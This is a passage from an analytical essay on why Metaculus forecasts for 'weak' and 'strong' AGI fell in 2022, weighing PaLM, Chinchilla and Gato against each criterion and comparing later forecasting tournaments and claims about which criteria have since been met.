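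The best results of the time came from AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that a version with one billion parameters did better than the 12-billion-parameter Codex at the interview and competition levels. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists that version's interview-level score as 5.6%. The score allowed up to five submissions per problem rather than one, chosen from 1,000 candidate solutions after discarding those that failed the examples in the problem statement. With 50,000 candidates, the score reached nearly 10%. The AlphaCode paper also reports that APPS often accepted wrong programs because its test cases did not catch every error, so the true rates were probably lower.

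None of the three models has a published APPS score. Chowdhery and colleagues tested PaLM on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises much easier than interview problems. It solved 26% on the first attempt, or 36% after further training on code. These scores show that a general language model could write some working programs, but they give no reason to think PaLM would come close to 90% on APPS.

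### School mathematics, and forecasts that fell behind

Nobody gave any of the three models the SAT mathematics section as images. PaLM and Chinchilla could not have taken it because they accepted only text. Gato could process images, but its captions were rudimentary, and Reed and colleagues did not test it on mathematics. *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* (2022), a post on a rationalist forum, puts AI at the 52nd percentile on the SAT that year. Even if correct, that figure is below the required 75th percentile, and the post does not describe a test using images of the mathematics section.

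Text-only tests give some idea of how the models would have done on the mathematical part of the task. Chinchilla's 32% on MMLU's high school mathematics suggests that it would have done badly. PaLM was better at word problems that need only arithmetic, but it solved under 9% of MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. On 30 June 2022, Google released Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It solved 50.3% of MATH when it produced many answers to each problem and chose the most common one, and about a third when it gave a single answer.

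This result embarrassed a set of forecasts made less than a year before. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who had worked on both MATH and MMLU, had commissioned a contest in August 2021 through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best published score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. In July 2022 Steinhardt compared the first year's predictions with the results:

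| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. On MMLU, Chinchilla had also passed the 63.4% they expected for June 2023. On MATH, a score close to the 52% they had expected for 2025 arrived three years early. Progress was slower than expected on the image test, which measured how well systems hold up against deliberate attempts to fool them.

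Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes were small, about $80 per participant for each benchmark over four years, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could draw. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group that had a strong forecasting record and used software without that limit. The MATH result of June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt's own expectations had been lower than the contest's. It therefore seems likely that the results surprised almost anyone who had thought about these benchmarks, not only poorly paid amateurs.

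The following year's results were less surprising. They fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own registered forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of the one for MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt concluded that the experts had done pretty well this time.

Only some of these results can have affected the Metaculus medians in the spring. Chinchilla's MMLU score was public from 29 March. Minerva came out after the weak median had dropped to about 2029, and the SAT criterion looked much harder in April than in July.

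### Montezuma's Revenge: copying is not exploring

Gato's Atari results don show progress on the weak question's video game criterion, which involves exploring the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games in its training set, and got more than twice the human score in 11, but *Montezuma's Revenge* was not among the 23. Reed and colleagues don't report how many of its rooms Gato explored.

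Gato's training also avoided the main difficulty of the game. For each Atari game, the researchers first trained a specialist program called Muesli on 200 million steps of play. They recorded about 20,000 of its games, found it best to keep those that scored at least 80% of the expert level, and trained Gato to predict the button Muesli had pressed at each moment. When Gato later played by itself, it normally began with a recorded demonstration in its memory.

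Finding the first points in *Montezuma's Revenge* takes a long time, but a program that imitates an expert's recorded play does not have to explore, because the recording supplies the right button press at every step. The expert's time should presumably count towards the 100 hours. Muesli's 200 million steps are more than nine times the 21.6 million frames available in 100 hours, even if each step took only one frame.

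The weak question's criterion concerns learning a new Atari game, and Reed and colleagues ran one relevant experiment. They kept all recordings of the Atari game *Boxing* out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on demonstrations of it. The earlier training gave no benefit, and a network that started from random parameters seemed to do better. The researchers suggested that *Boxing* looked too different from everything else in the training data. The earlier training did help on some other new tasks, including balancing a pole.

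Other programs had come closer to meeting the exploration requirement before 2022. In 2018, OpenAI researchers built one that earned an internal reward for reaching screens it could not predict, and it sometimes found all 24 rooms. It needed about two billion frames, or some 9,100 hours of play. To meet the criterion, a system would have had to learn about ninety times faster, and none of the three models narrowed that gap. Reed and colleagues noted that Gato could in principle learn from the results of its own play, but they had not trained it that way.

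### Stacking blocks and building a Ferrari

Gato was the only one of the three to control a robot. Its arm had 20 seconds to put a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one. It made 200 attempts with each of five sets of shapes that were absent from its training data, and succeeded in 24.5%, 50.5% and 66.5% of attempts with three of those sets. An earlier program that could only stack blocks had managed 23%, 39.3% and 66% with the same three. Gato was therefore about as good as an existing specialist. That is impressive for a network that also played Atari, but it did little to advance what robots could do.

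Gato could learn a variation of its stacking task from fairly little new data. The researchers spent under three hours recording 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue object on a green one, then fine-tuned Gato on them together with some simulated examples. It then succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the recordings succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Assembling the model car is a much harder problem than Gato's stacking task. A system would have to read instructions, find the right parts among many, join them precisely and in the right order, and notice when something had gone wrong. Gato read no instructions for stacking. The researchers also cut its context to a single step so that it could respond quickly enough to control the arm. It therefore chose each movement from the current camera and sensor readings, with no record of what it had just done. None of the three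 models attempted any assembly with a real robot.

### The two Turing tests

Nobody gave any of the models a Turing test, either the Loebner kind or the two-hour adversarial kind. Outsiders could not have done so that spring, because the companies did not give them access to the models. DeepMind's documentation for Chinchilla rules out a public release, and Reed and colleagues wrote that they were not deploying Gato to any users.

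The little evidence in the papers is discouraging for Gato. Reed and colleagues chose the sample conversations by hand, and still described its replies as "often superficial or factually incorrect". PaLM was much better with language, and much of its training text was conversation, so it could presumably have kept up casual chat for a while. We can't infer from this how it would have done against a judge looking for weaknesses.

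The models faced other obstacles in the strong question's two-hour test. PaLM and Chinchilla could not process images or audio, and Gato could process images but not audio. PaLM could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, and Gato only 1,024. A two-hour conversation would normally be much longer, so a judge could have exposed either model by asking about something from the first ten minutes, even if the model had scored higher on MMLU or WinoGrande.

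### No single model had all the scores

The best results came from different models, and the unified-system clause does not allow combining them. PaLM had the best language scores but could not process images or take actions, while Gato could do both but was 450 times smaller. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small because a larger network would have been too slow to control the robot arm, and they left combining its abilities with PaLM's to future work. They found that the largest of three versions of Gato performed best, and expected faster hardware to permit larger ones.

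Gato also fell short of the integration that the clause describes. Reed and colleagues report no test in which it talked about a game while playing it, or explained what it was doing with the blocks. Gato did show that one set of parameters could hold all these skills, though at a modest level. The table below gives the state of each criterion in spring 2022.

| Question | Criterion | Best result before spring 2022 | Best result from the three models | Remaining gap |
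|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test at Loebner silver-medal standard | No program had won silver | No test | Unknown |
| Weak | WinoGrande, 90% | GPT-3, 77.7%; fine-tuned specialist, 91.3% | PaLM, 85.1% | About 5 points for a general model |
| Weak | SAT mathematics from images, 75th percentile | No comparable result | No test | Unknown |
| Weak | *Montezuma's Revenge*, 24 rooms in under 100 hours | 24 rooms in about 9,100 hours | No result for the rooms | Learning about 90 times faster |
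| Strong | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio | No test | No test | Unknown |
| Strong | Assembly of a model car | Robot arms that stacked blocks | Gato, stacking blocks | No assembly attempted |
| Strong | MMLU, average of 90% | Gopher, 60.0% | PaLM, 69.3% | About 21 points |
| Strong | MMLU, 75% in every subject | Gopher, 12 of 57 subjects | Chinchilla, 29 of 57 subjects | 28 subjects, the worst by 44 points |
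| Strong | APPS interview level, 90% on the first attempt | GPT-Neo, 0.57%; AlphaCode, 5.6% with five attempts | No test | About 89 points |

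## The view that the new results justified earlier dates

PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato all fell well short of both sets of criteria, but the forecasters were estimating when some later system would meet them. They could reasonably have moved their dates a long way if the new models removed a major doubt about that later system, and David Johnston had such a doubt.

### Johnston's doubt about a single system

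In the discussion under Jotto999's post, Johnston had worried that nobody would bother to combine language and game playing until AI had "substantially overshot" the separate tasks. After Gato combined them, Johnston no longer thought such a delay was likely, and went from predicting 2034 to predicting 2026.

This is good evidence that at least one forecaster responded to the question as written. Johnston had a specific reason, based on the resolution criteria, for expecting a late date, and Gato was directly relevant to it. But Johnston was one of about 500 forecasters and also deferred somewhat to the community, whose median was falling at the time. We therefore can't attribute all eight years to Gato.

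Chris Leong, who wrote about the April drop before Gato came out, took the new dates seriously for a different reason. Leong thought the implications of any system meeting the criteria would "surely be immense", and concluded that people should prepare for AGI to arrive soon, for example by speeding up work on AI alignment.

Leong did not spell out the implications, but the criteria suggest some. A program that explored *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play would learn from experience far faster than the programs of 2022, and one that reliably passed the Turing test could keep up a convincing conversation with a suspicious stranger. Nobody had anything close to a single system with both abilities. That is a reason to care about the date, but it doesn't show whether the date should have moved.

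### Why the hardest criterion matters most

A question with several criteria can't resolve until a system meets the last of them. Let T₁ to T₄ be the dates at which AI could first meet each of the four criteria separately, and let D be any further delay before someone combines the abilities in one system. The question then resolves at

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄) + D

Suppose a forecaster gives these invented chances that AI will be able to meet each of the weak question's criteria by 2033: 0.6 for the Turing test, 0.9 for WinoGrande, 0.85 for the SAT and 0.8 for *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is the product, 0.37. After seeing a new language model, the forecaster raises WinoGrande and the SAT to 0.99 each. The joint chance rises only to 0.47. Even complete certainty about those two would raise it only to 0.48, which is the chance of meeting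 the other two criteria.

The criteria might instead be so closely linked that any system able to pass the hardest, the Turing test, could pass the rest. The joint chance is then the chance of passing the Turing test, 0.6, and the good news about WinoGrande and the SAT does not change it.

The forecast also depends on the chance that someone will have combined the abilities by 2033, if they exist by then. The forecaster might put this chance at 0.6, then raise it to 0.95 because of Gato.

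| Invented forecast for 2033 | If the criteria are independent | If the hardest criterion decides |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities only, before the new models | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Abilities only, with WinoGrande and the SAT at 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| With a 0.6 chance of integration | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| With a 0.95 chance of integration | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| With both changes | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The news about integration raises the chance by more than half in both columns. In the right-hand column, it raises the chance above 0.5, so the median moves from after 2033 to before it. Progress on the two easier criteria raises the chance a little in one column and not at all in the other.

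The truth probably lies between the two columns, since the same advances often help with several tasks. In the discussion under *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, one commenter considered the extreme case of an AI that could do all the software work of AI research, and expected it to be able to pass the Turing test soon afterwards. Such an AI could presumably help with the other criteria too.

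The same post gives some support for treating the Turing test as the hardest criterion. Its author had found that an unpractised judge could typically tell a program from a person with two minutes of questions, while in the Loebner finals experts asked questions for 100 minutes. Writing in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the author found it hard to imagine how a system could meet all the weak criteria by July 2024. Metaculus forecasters then gave that a 25% chance.

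If the Turing test was the main obstacle, PaLM's score on WinoGrande was not a good reason to move the date much. But PaLM might also have been evidence about the Turing test. In the invented example, raising the chance of meeting that criterion from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the combined chance in the independent case from 0.37 to 0.49, which is more than the other two criteria could add together. A forecaster who saw PaLM explain jokes and concluded that programs would soon be much better at conversation had a reasonable argument for an earlier date. The argument was indirect because nobody had given PaLM a Turing test.

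Medians can also move a long way when beliefs change only moderately. Another invented forecaster might be sure that the separate abilities will exist by 2026, but give a 40% chance that someone will combine them immediately and a 60% chance that nobody will do so until 2042. The median is then 2042. If Gato raises the 40% to 60%, the median becomes 2026, sixteen years earlier. Real forecasts are smoother and would move less abruptly, but the example shows how someone could move their median eight years earlier because of Gato without thinking that Gato was close to passing any of the tests.

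### Whether Gato was evidence of integration

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, objected in the discussion under Jotto999's post that Gato "just put together components that were already published" in the previous few years, and that the Metaculus forecasts should therefore have moved sooner.

Johnston's reasoning does not depend on the components being new. Johnston had doubted that anyone would put them together, so learning that someone had was still informative.

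Reed and colleagues cited an earlier version of the idea, a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for "one big net for everything". But as far as they knew, nobody had reported training a single network on hundreds of vision, language and control tasks using a large modern transformer, the design behind most language models. Twenty researchers at a leading laboratory worked on the paper, which is some evidence that the combination interested people.

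Gato was also cheap to train. A commenter in a forum thread about Reed and colleagues' paper calculated that training it took 256 of Google's chips four days, which would have cost about $49,000 at public rental prices. The commenter also estimated that PaLM cost more than $11 million to train, and that the same budget could train a Gato about 106 times larger. These figures leave out the cost of training the specialist programs that Gato copied, but they suggest that the cost of training Gato itself was unlikely to delay a well-funded laboratory for long.

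Another commenter in the thread concluded that anyone with specialised programs for hundreds or thousands of tasks could now combine them in a "pretty straightforward" way, by converting all the data to tokens and training one transformer on it. A third was impressed that new tasks did not seem to harm performance on the old ones, but the Atari results don't quite support this. A version that Reed and colleagues trained on Atari alone reached human level in 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. Combining everything in a network of Gato's size therefore seems to have weakened its performance on Atari, although the researchers took the result as a sign that a larger Gato would do better.

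Oliver Sourbut played devil's advocate in *Gato's Generalisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Sourbut considered Gato no more general than the collection of specialists whose behaviour it had learned to imitate. Training on related tasks helped it learn a new one, but training on unrelated tasks was useless or even harmful. Sourbut guessed that the network recognised each kind of task from the form of its input and then used skills it had learned mostly separately. Sourbut proposed testing whether a simple classifier could identify the task from the activity in the network's early layers.

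If this guess is right, Gato resembled the "cobbled together" set of sub-systems that the unified-system clause is meant to exclude, except that its parts shared one network. A commenter in the forum thread wondered whether Gato could quickly learn to stack objects and compose a relevant poem, which would combine two of its skills. If not, the commenter thought, DeepMind had "merely" made one program do what several had done before. Reed and colleagues did not report an experiment of this kind.

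Sourbut nevertheless accepted that Gato showed many tasks could be put into one model. That is nearly enough to support Johnston's argument, because Johnston's doubt was about what researchers would choose to build. The weak results on transfer still matter indirectly, because if training on language does not make a program better at games, researchers have less reason to keep combining the two.

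Readers of *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, a May 2022 summary for non-technical readers, drew different conclusions from Gato's results. One noticed that text training had not helped with image tasks, and that training on everything seemed to have hurt performance on the robot task. This made the reader slightly more inclined to expect a future of many specialised AI services, although a single general system still seemed much more likely. Another called Gato strong evidence for single systems, because the long-standing problems with training on many tasks had largely disappeared even in such a small model. OpenAI's early GPT models had also often been worse than specialised programs, and later ones had improved greatly with size. The same commenter pointed to Adept, a venture-funded company that planned to train large general models on every kind of software use.

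Both readings are reasonable, which suggests that Gato should have raised the chance of integration without making it nearly certain. In the invented example, the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.95, which means the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 19:1. To justify that change, Gato would have to be about thirteen times as likely to appear if someone was going to build a qualifying system promptly as it would be otherwise. This ratio seems too high, since DeepMind could easily have published Gato as a one-off demonstration. If Gato was four times as likely, the chance of integration would rise from 0.6 to 0.86, and the overall chance in the independent case would rise from 0.22 to 0.31, which is still a substantial increase.

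Later events suggest that the delay still mattered. In *Is weakly general AI already possible?*, a forum discussion from the time of GPT-4, one participant argued that if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile to do so. Another found it amusing that a text-only program might fall short only because it could not play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

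Something like this may have happened. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarises a March 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. According to the summary, different OpenAI models had arguably met three of the four criteria for weak AGI: GPT-4.5 the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT. Only the Atari game remained. Forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

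The list is generous, since GPT-3 scored only 77.7% on WinoGrande and the unified-system clause rules out combining the successes of three separate models. But if the list is roughly right, language models advanced very quickly, and the question stayed unresolved because of a game that nobody needed them to play. Johnston had worried about this outcome before Gato. It may still have been reasonable to worry less about it in May 2022, when a leading laboratory had just trained one model to both chat and play Atari games.

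### How large a revision each question could support

Gato came too late to explain most of the shift on the weak question, where the median had already fallen about eleven years by 21 April. Johnston's reason can support the later drop of about three years, and could have supported a larger one, but the April drop has to be justified in some other way.

The case for earlier dates has to rest on what PaLM and Chinchilla implied about the harder criteria. PaLM made a convincing conversational program easier to imagine and did well on arithmetic word problems, while Chinchilla showed that developers could get better models from the same amount of computing. These are decent reasons to expect the Turing test and SAT criteria to be met several years earlier. Neither model provided any evidence about *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a forecaster who considered the game the main obstacle should hardly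 have changed their forecast.

A forecaster who thought all four tasks were nearly within reach could justify a larger revision. Ryan Carey, replying to Leong on 12 April, described them as "already almost solved". He was too optimistic about the Turing test and the game. But for a forecaster who agreed with him, almost the only remaining uncertainty was when somebody would combine the abilities, so Gato was very important news.

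A revision of several years on the weak question therefore seems well supported. A revision of the full fifteen years is harder to defend, but not absurd for someone who had expected a long delay before integration and also took PaLM as a sign of rapid progress in conversation. Too little evidence exists to say how many forecasters reasoned this way.

The strong question's median fell further than the weak one's over the weeks that included Gato's announcement. *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* gives a Metaculus date of 2035, about a decade earlier than before the announcement, based on 423 predictions. It describes a Turing test with text, images and sound, so the date must be for the strong question. The drop also fits that question's median of 2045 on 20 April.

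Gato is a poor justification for those ten years, because the strong question's individual tasks were much further from being solved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chances of meeting its criteria by 2035 were 0.4 for the two-hour Turing test, 0.4 for the model car, 0.8 for MMLU and 0.7 for APPS. If the criteria are independent, raising the chance of integration from 0.6 to 0.95 increases the overall chance from about 5% to 9%. If they are so closely linked that the chance of meeting all four equals the lowest individual chance, the increase is from 24% to 38%. The median stays later than 2035 in both cases, because the overall chance is still below 50%.

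Gato learned by imitation, which could help with integration without bringing the harder tasks much closer. It needed demonstrations, so a program or person had to be able to do a task first. One commenter in the thread about Reed and colleagues' paper argued that the demonstrations would supply most of the intelligence that a larger Gato gained. A commenter on the non-technical summary replied to a similar criticism that an imitator can sometimes surpass its teachers by avoiding their random mistakes and combining their strengths. That might turn a clumsy car-building program into a competent one. In 2022, however, the relevant specialist programs had only got as far as stacking blocks, and the best programs for APPS solved only a few percent of the interview-level problems.

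## The view that the criteria came closer and general intelligence did not

Ryan Carey warned people not to read too much into the weak question's median, calling its four tasks "already almost solved". He told Leong that a single system that could do all four would still not be enough to automate all human work. If Carey was right, forecasters could have had good reasons to expect the question to resolve early without expecting machines to replace human workers in general.

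The tasks are all short. A student finishes the SAT mathematics section in an hour or two, and a reader answers a WinoGrande question in seconds. Much paid work consists of projects that run for weeks, so a system could pass every test on the list and still lose track of a project by its second day.

David Mathers pointed out in March 2023, in the discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, that neither question's definition requires anything "inherently transformative", such as the automation of all labour. Researchers use "transformative AI" to mean software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a far higher standard than reaching a certain exam score and playing a video game.

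Some people think even the strong question's criteria are too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a betting market on whether it would be absurd to call the system that settles the Metaculus question AGI. The market creator's rough test is whether the system has a fundamental limitation that would stop it from, say, running a company or developing new medicines. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but very few people have traded, and the creator will decide the answer.

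### Whether one system for four tasks would be general

Defenders of the questions reply that the criteria test for general intelligence mainly by requiring a single unified system to do all four tasks. The tasks are very different from each other, so a system that could do them all could presumably do many other things too.

The clause rules out a bundle of separate programs, but not special training. A developer could fine-tune an existing language model on mathematics problems, WinoGrande sentences and recordings of *Montezuma's Revenge*. One set of parameters would handle all three tasks, and the model could talk about the game while playing it. It might be no better at anything else, and fine-tuning can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Gato had already learned hundreds of tasks, and that training didn't help it with a new Atari game.

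The Turing test is different, because the conversation can be about anything and nobody can train a system narrowly for that. A judge can explain a new card game and ask for the best move, or return after an hour to something the machine said at the start. So how general a system must be to meet the weak criteria depends mostly on how hard the judges try.

Matthew Barnett seems to have reached a similar conclusion. After helping to write the strong question's criteria, he wrote a separate question about a long, informed, adversarial Turing test and recommended it as a clearer definition of AGI than the original one. The test doesn't include an exam, game or robot. It can use any format or medium that lets the participants communicate in natural language, and the human participants must do their best to prove that they are human.

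Barnett's pass mark also solves a problem with the Loebner medal, which a flawless imitator would miss nearly a third of the time by bad luck. Suppose that one machine and five people take part, and each judge names the likeliest impostor. The machine passes if at least half the judges name a person. If it is indistinguishable from the people, each judge names a person with probability 5/6. With four judges deciding independently, the chance that at least two do so is

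1 − (1/6)⁴ − 4(5/6)(1/6)³ ≈ 0.98

A machine with a detectable weakness would therefore find the test hard to pass, while a machine without one would almost certainly pass. Manifold used the same idea for the "AGI clock" on its website. A comment under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* quotes the rules of the market behind the clock, which require a high-quality adversarial Turing test and refer traders to Barnett's question for suitable criteria.

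### Whether forecasters answered the criteria or the title

Carey's account of the shift works only if forecasters were predicting when the written criteria would be met. If they read "general AI" in the title and gave their opinion on when human-level machines would arrive, the fact that WinoGrande was nearly solved cannot explain why the medians fell.

Some readers did confuse the two. When the median for the weak question was 2042, one report on global risks presented it as the date when AI systems would be better than humans at all relevant tasks. When challenged, its author replied that the term "AGI" had seemed to imply this.

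At least some forecasters paid attention to the criteria. On 20 April 2022 the median forecast was 2032 for the weak AGI question and 2045 for the strong one, although both titles ask about a "general AI system". Forecasters who considered only the idea of AGI would not have put the two dates thirteen years apart. The word "weakly" might have been enough to separate them, but some forecasters had plainly read further. David Johnston's forecast, for example, depended on the unified-system clause. Similarly, a trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet 500 in play money on "no" and gave *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system requirement as the reasons.

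A third Metaculus question, on how many months will pass between the creation of a "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, gives some evidence against this view. A superintelligent system should be able to do everything on the strong question's list, or at least design a robot that could, so the strong question's date should come no later than superintelligence, apart from delays in testing. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a forum discussion about career choice, one participant was confused by the 11-year gap between the weak and strong dates, given that forecasters expected superintelligence only about 10 months after the first AGI. Another replied that the inconsistency remained even though at least two people had already pointed it out.

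It has since become much smaller. The medians of all three questions appear in an early copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, from when 1,523 people had made forecasts, and in a copy from late October 2025, which credits the question to Anthony (2020). Metaculus listed them again in mid-2026.

| Date of reading | Weak median | Strong median | Months between them | Expected months from weak AGI to superintelligence |
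|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 2027 | 2038 | About 132 | About 10 |
| Copy with 1,523 forecasters | October 2027 | July 2032 | 57 | 42.2 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 |

These medians do not strictly contradict each other, because the median of a gap can differ from the gap between two medians. Suppose that a forecaster considers three futures equally likely, and expects superintelligence in the same year as the strong system:

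| Invented future | Weak system | Strong system and superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2038 | 12 years |
| B | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| C | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |
| Median | 2027 | 2038 | 1 year |

The two medians are 11 years apart, but the median gap is one year. Someone who agreed with Carey might even hold this view. In future A, a developer meets the weak criteria early with a rather narrow system, and general intelligence arrives 12 years later. In futures B and C, only a truly general system meets them, and superintelligence follows quickly.

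It seems unlikely that many people had this in mind. Far fewer people answered the third question, 332 compared with about 1,700 for the weak one in October 2025, and they may have had different views. A simpler explanation is that "weak AGI" meant different things in different questions. Someone who forecasts ten months from weak AGI to superintelligence is probably imagining a machine that can do AI research, but a program that passes an old exam and explores 24 rooms of an Atari game need not be able to improve anything. So at least some forecasters seem to have based their answers on what the term suggested to them rather than on the listed criteria.

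### The 2022 tournament

Another group made forecasts on nearly the same criteria, under very different conditions, in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months of 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments on shorter-run questions, and 89 experts on AI and other global risks. Hadshar reports their forecasts as of 31 October 2022.

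The tournament's question about "advanced AI" combined parts of the two Metaculus questions:

| | Weak question | Tournament question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Loebner silver-medal standard | Two hours, adversarial | Two hours, adversarial |
| Knowledge and reasoning | WinoGrande and SAT mathematics | Questions across diverse fields | MMLU |
| Programming | None | APPS, interview level | APPS, interview level |
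| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model car | No | No | Yes |
| Median on 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2060 (superforecasters), 2046 (experts) | 2040 |

Hadshar ranks the tournament's criteria as harder to meet than the weak question's and easier than the strong question's. If the groups had agreed about AI, the tournament's medians should have fallen between those questions' medians of 2028 and 2040. Instead, the experts' median was six years later than the strong question's and the superforecasters' was twenty years later, even though the tournament's criteria did not require a robot. The wording of the criteria cannot explain this difference, so it must come from who took part and how they made their forecasts.

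Anyone could forecast on Metaculus, and those who chose an AI question were probably more interested in AI than most people. The tournament recruited participants and put them into teams, which discussed the questions in four stages and wrote up their reasons. It offered prizes for good explanations. Nobody can score a forecast for 2060 before the prizes are due, so for long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful work but can discourage unusual answers. The spread of the superforecasters' median estimates shrank by about 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts grew by about 35%.

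The tournament had its own weaknesses. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered this question, and just nine of those experts specialised in AI. Superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved fairly soon, and there is little evidence on how well they forecast technology decades ahead. The superforecasters were also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Even so, that interval began seven years after the date by which Metaculus forecasters gave the weak criteria even odds of being met.

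After the tournament, participants answered a survey that bears more directly on Carey's distinction. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although they had given even odds that a system would meet the tournament's criteria by 2060. Experts gave it a 25% chance by 2070, compared with even odds of a system meeting the criteria by 2046. Both groups evidently expected a system to meet the criteria long before AGI, as the survey defined it, arrived.

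The size of that gap is less certain, because the answers depended heavily on how the organisers asked. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. The tournament had asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters put the chance at 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those points gives about 42% by 2070, three times their answer in the survey. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy, and participants did not discuss their answers.

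The tournament therefore supports Carey's view that there was a large gap between the tests and general intelligence, but not his view that the tests were almost solved. Its participants were answering a harder question than the one Carey discussed, which had no programming and a shorter Turing test, so they could have agreed with him about the weak question and still given late dates for their own.

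### What became of the criteria

By early 2026, people commonly said that only the Atari game was left. Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor, said so on X on 14 February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus [sic] Bet Update* (2026). He gave the same list of models and tests as in the March 2026 post, which cited the researcher Stefan Schubert. Blockchain.News describes both men's posts as discussion points rather than validated results.

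The claim that GPT-3 passed the Winograd challenge is the easiest to check, and GPT-3 did not meet that criterion. It scored just under 90% on the original sentences, but the criterion calls for a robust version, and GPT-3's score on WinoGrande was far too low. The general point about common-sense tests still seems right, since models have improved a great deal since 2023.

The Turing test claim rests mainly on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Students and paid online participants exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. When they gave it minimal instructions, the judges chose it 36% of the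 time.

This result is striking, and one could reasonably say it meets the weak question's criterion, since the judges were fooled more than half the time, the standard for a Loebner silver medal. However, a round in the 2018 Loebner finals lasted 25 minutes, five times as long as this test, which gives an experienced judge many more ways to catch a machine. The result falls much further short of the strong question's two-hour test with images and audio, or Barnett's version with expert judges.

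A commercial chatbot can also fail a Turing test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, most chatbots will refuse with a recognisable lecture, and the judge will know at once that it is a chatbot. A developer could train a version that doesn't respond this way, but someone would have to want one for the test.

The dispute over the SAT concerns the training data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, well above the required 600. But the criterion still required then that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Models like GPT-4 have very probably seen more, and developers have little reason to publish exactly what they used. A later model trained on more text would do better at the mathematics but be less likely to meet the limit. Under a strict reading, the criterion could stay unmet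 however good models become at mathematics, unless someone trains a model with the SAT papers removed.

### The Atari game

*Montezuma's Revenge* is the criterion commentators most often treat as unmet, though some consider it met in spirit. A blogger argued that the criterion was met in spirit in whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, after testing the first version of Operator, an OpenAI agent that browses the web by looking at the screen and clicking. The blogger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a simple platform game with hazards, a ladder and a grappling tool, designed so that Operator could make out the objects despite its poor vision.

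Operator worked out what most of the objects did and used the grappling tool to save time. It then got stuck on the ladder because it could not see that it was moving up. It asked for help after seven minutes. The blogger explained that it had fallen off, asked why it kept moving left, and finally told it to keep pressing "up" until a message appeared. Operator won half a minute later.

The blogger concluded that current systems satisfy the game criterion "per its original intention", since Operator could form plans and correct its mistakes in an unfamiliar game. This reading is generous, because the criterion requires a system to learn from the screen and the standard controls, and the blogger admits that Operator was far from able to handle the original game's visuals and movements. Operator also needed a person to tell it what was happening on the screen, and its game was tiny compared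 with the original's 24-room pyramid. The experiment suggests that reasoning was no longer the main obstacle, but Operator would have failed the actual test.

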